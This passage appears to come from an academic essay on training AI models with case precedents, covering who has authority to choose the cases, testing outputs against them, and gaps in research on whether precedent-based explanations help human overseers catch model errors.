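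Caputo's proposal avoids some of these problems because it concerns the later stages of training, where developers can choose the cases deliberately and record their reasons. Caputo also points out that precedent doesn't bind human judges absolutely either. But a court has public authority to settle disputed questions, while a company that picks the cases for its own model has only the authority that its customers or the law give it. The choice of cases would need public scrutiny, or the company would be in the litigator's position and the model in the lower court's. Training on the cases would not guarantee that the model follows them, so someone would still have to test its outputs against them.

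None of this research tested whether overseers catch more of a model's errors when they can argue from precedents. Chen and Zhang's study comes closest, but its participants decided cases themselves and had no model output to accept or overrule. Prakken and Ratsma ran only computational experiments and say that tests with people are needed. They mention a study in which people considered decisions less just when the explanation cited similar cases than when it took other forms, and suggest that people may have understood those explanations better. A loan applicant may understand that a bank refused them because of what two other borrowers did with their loans, and still object to that reason.
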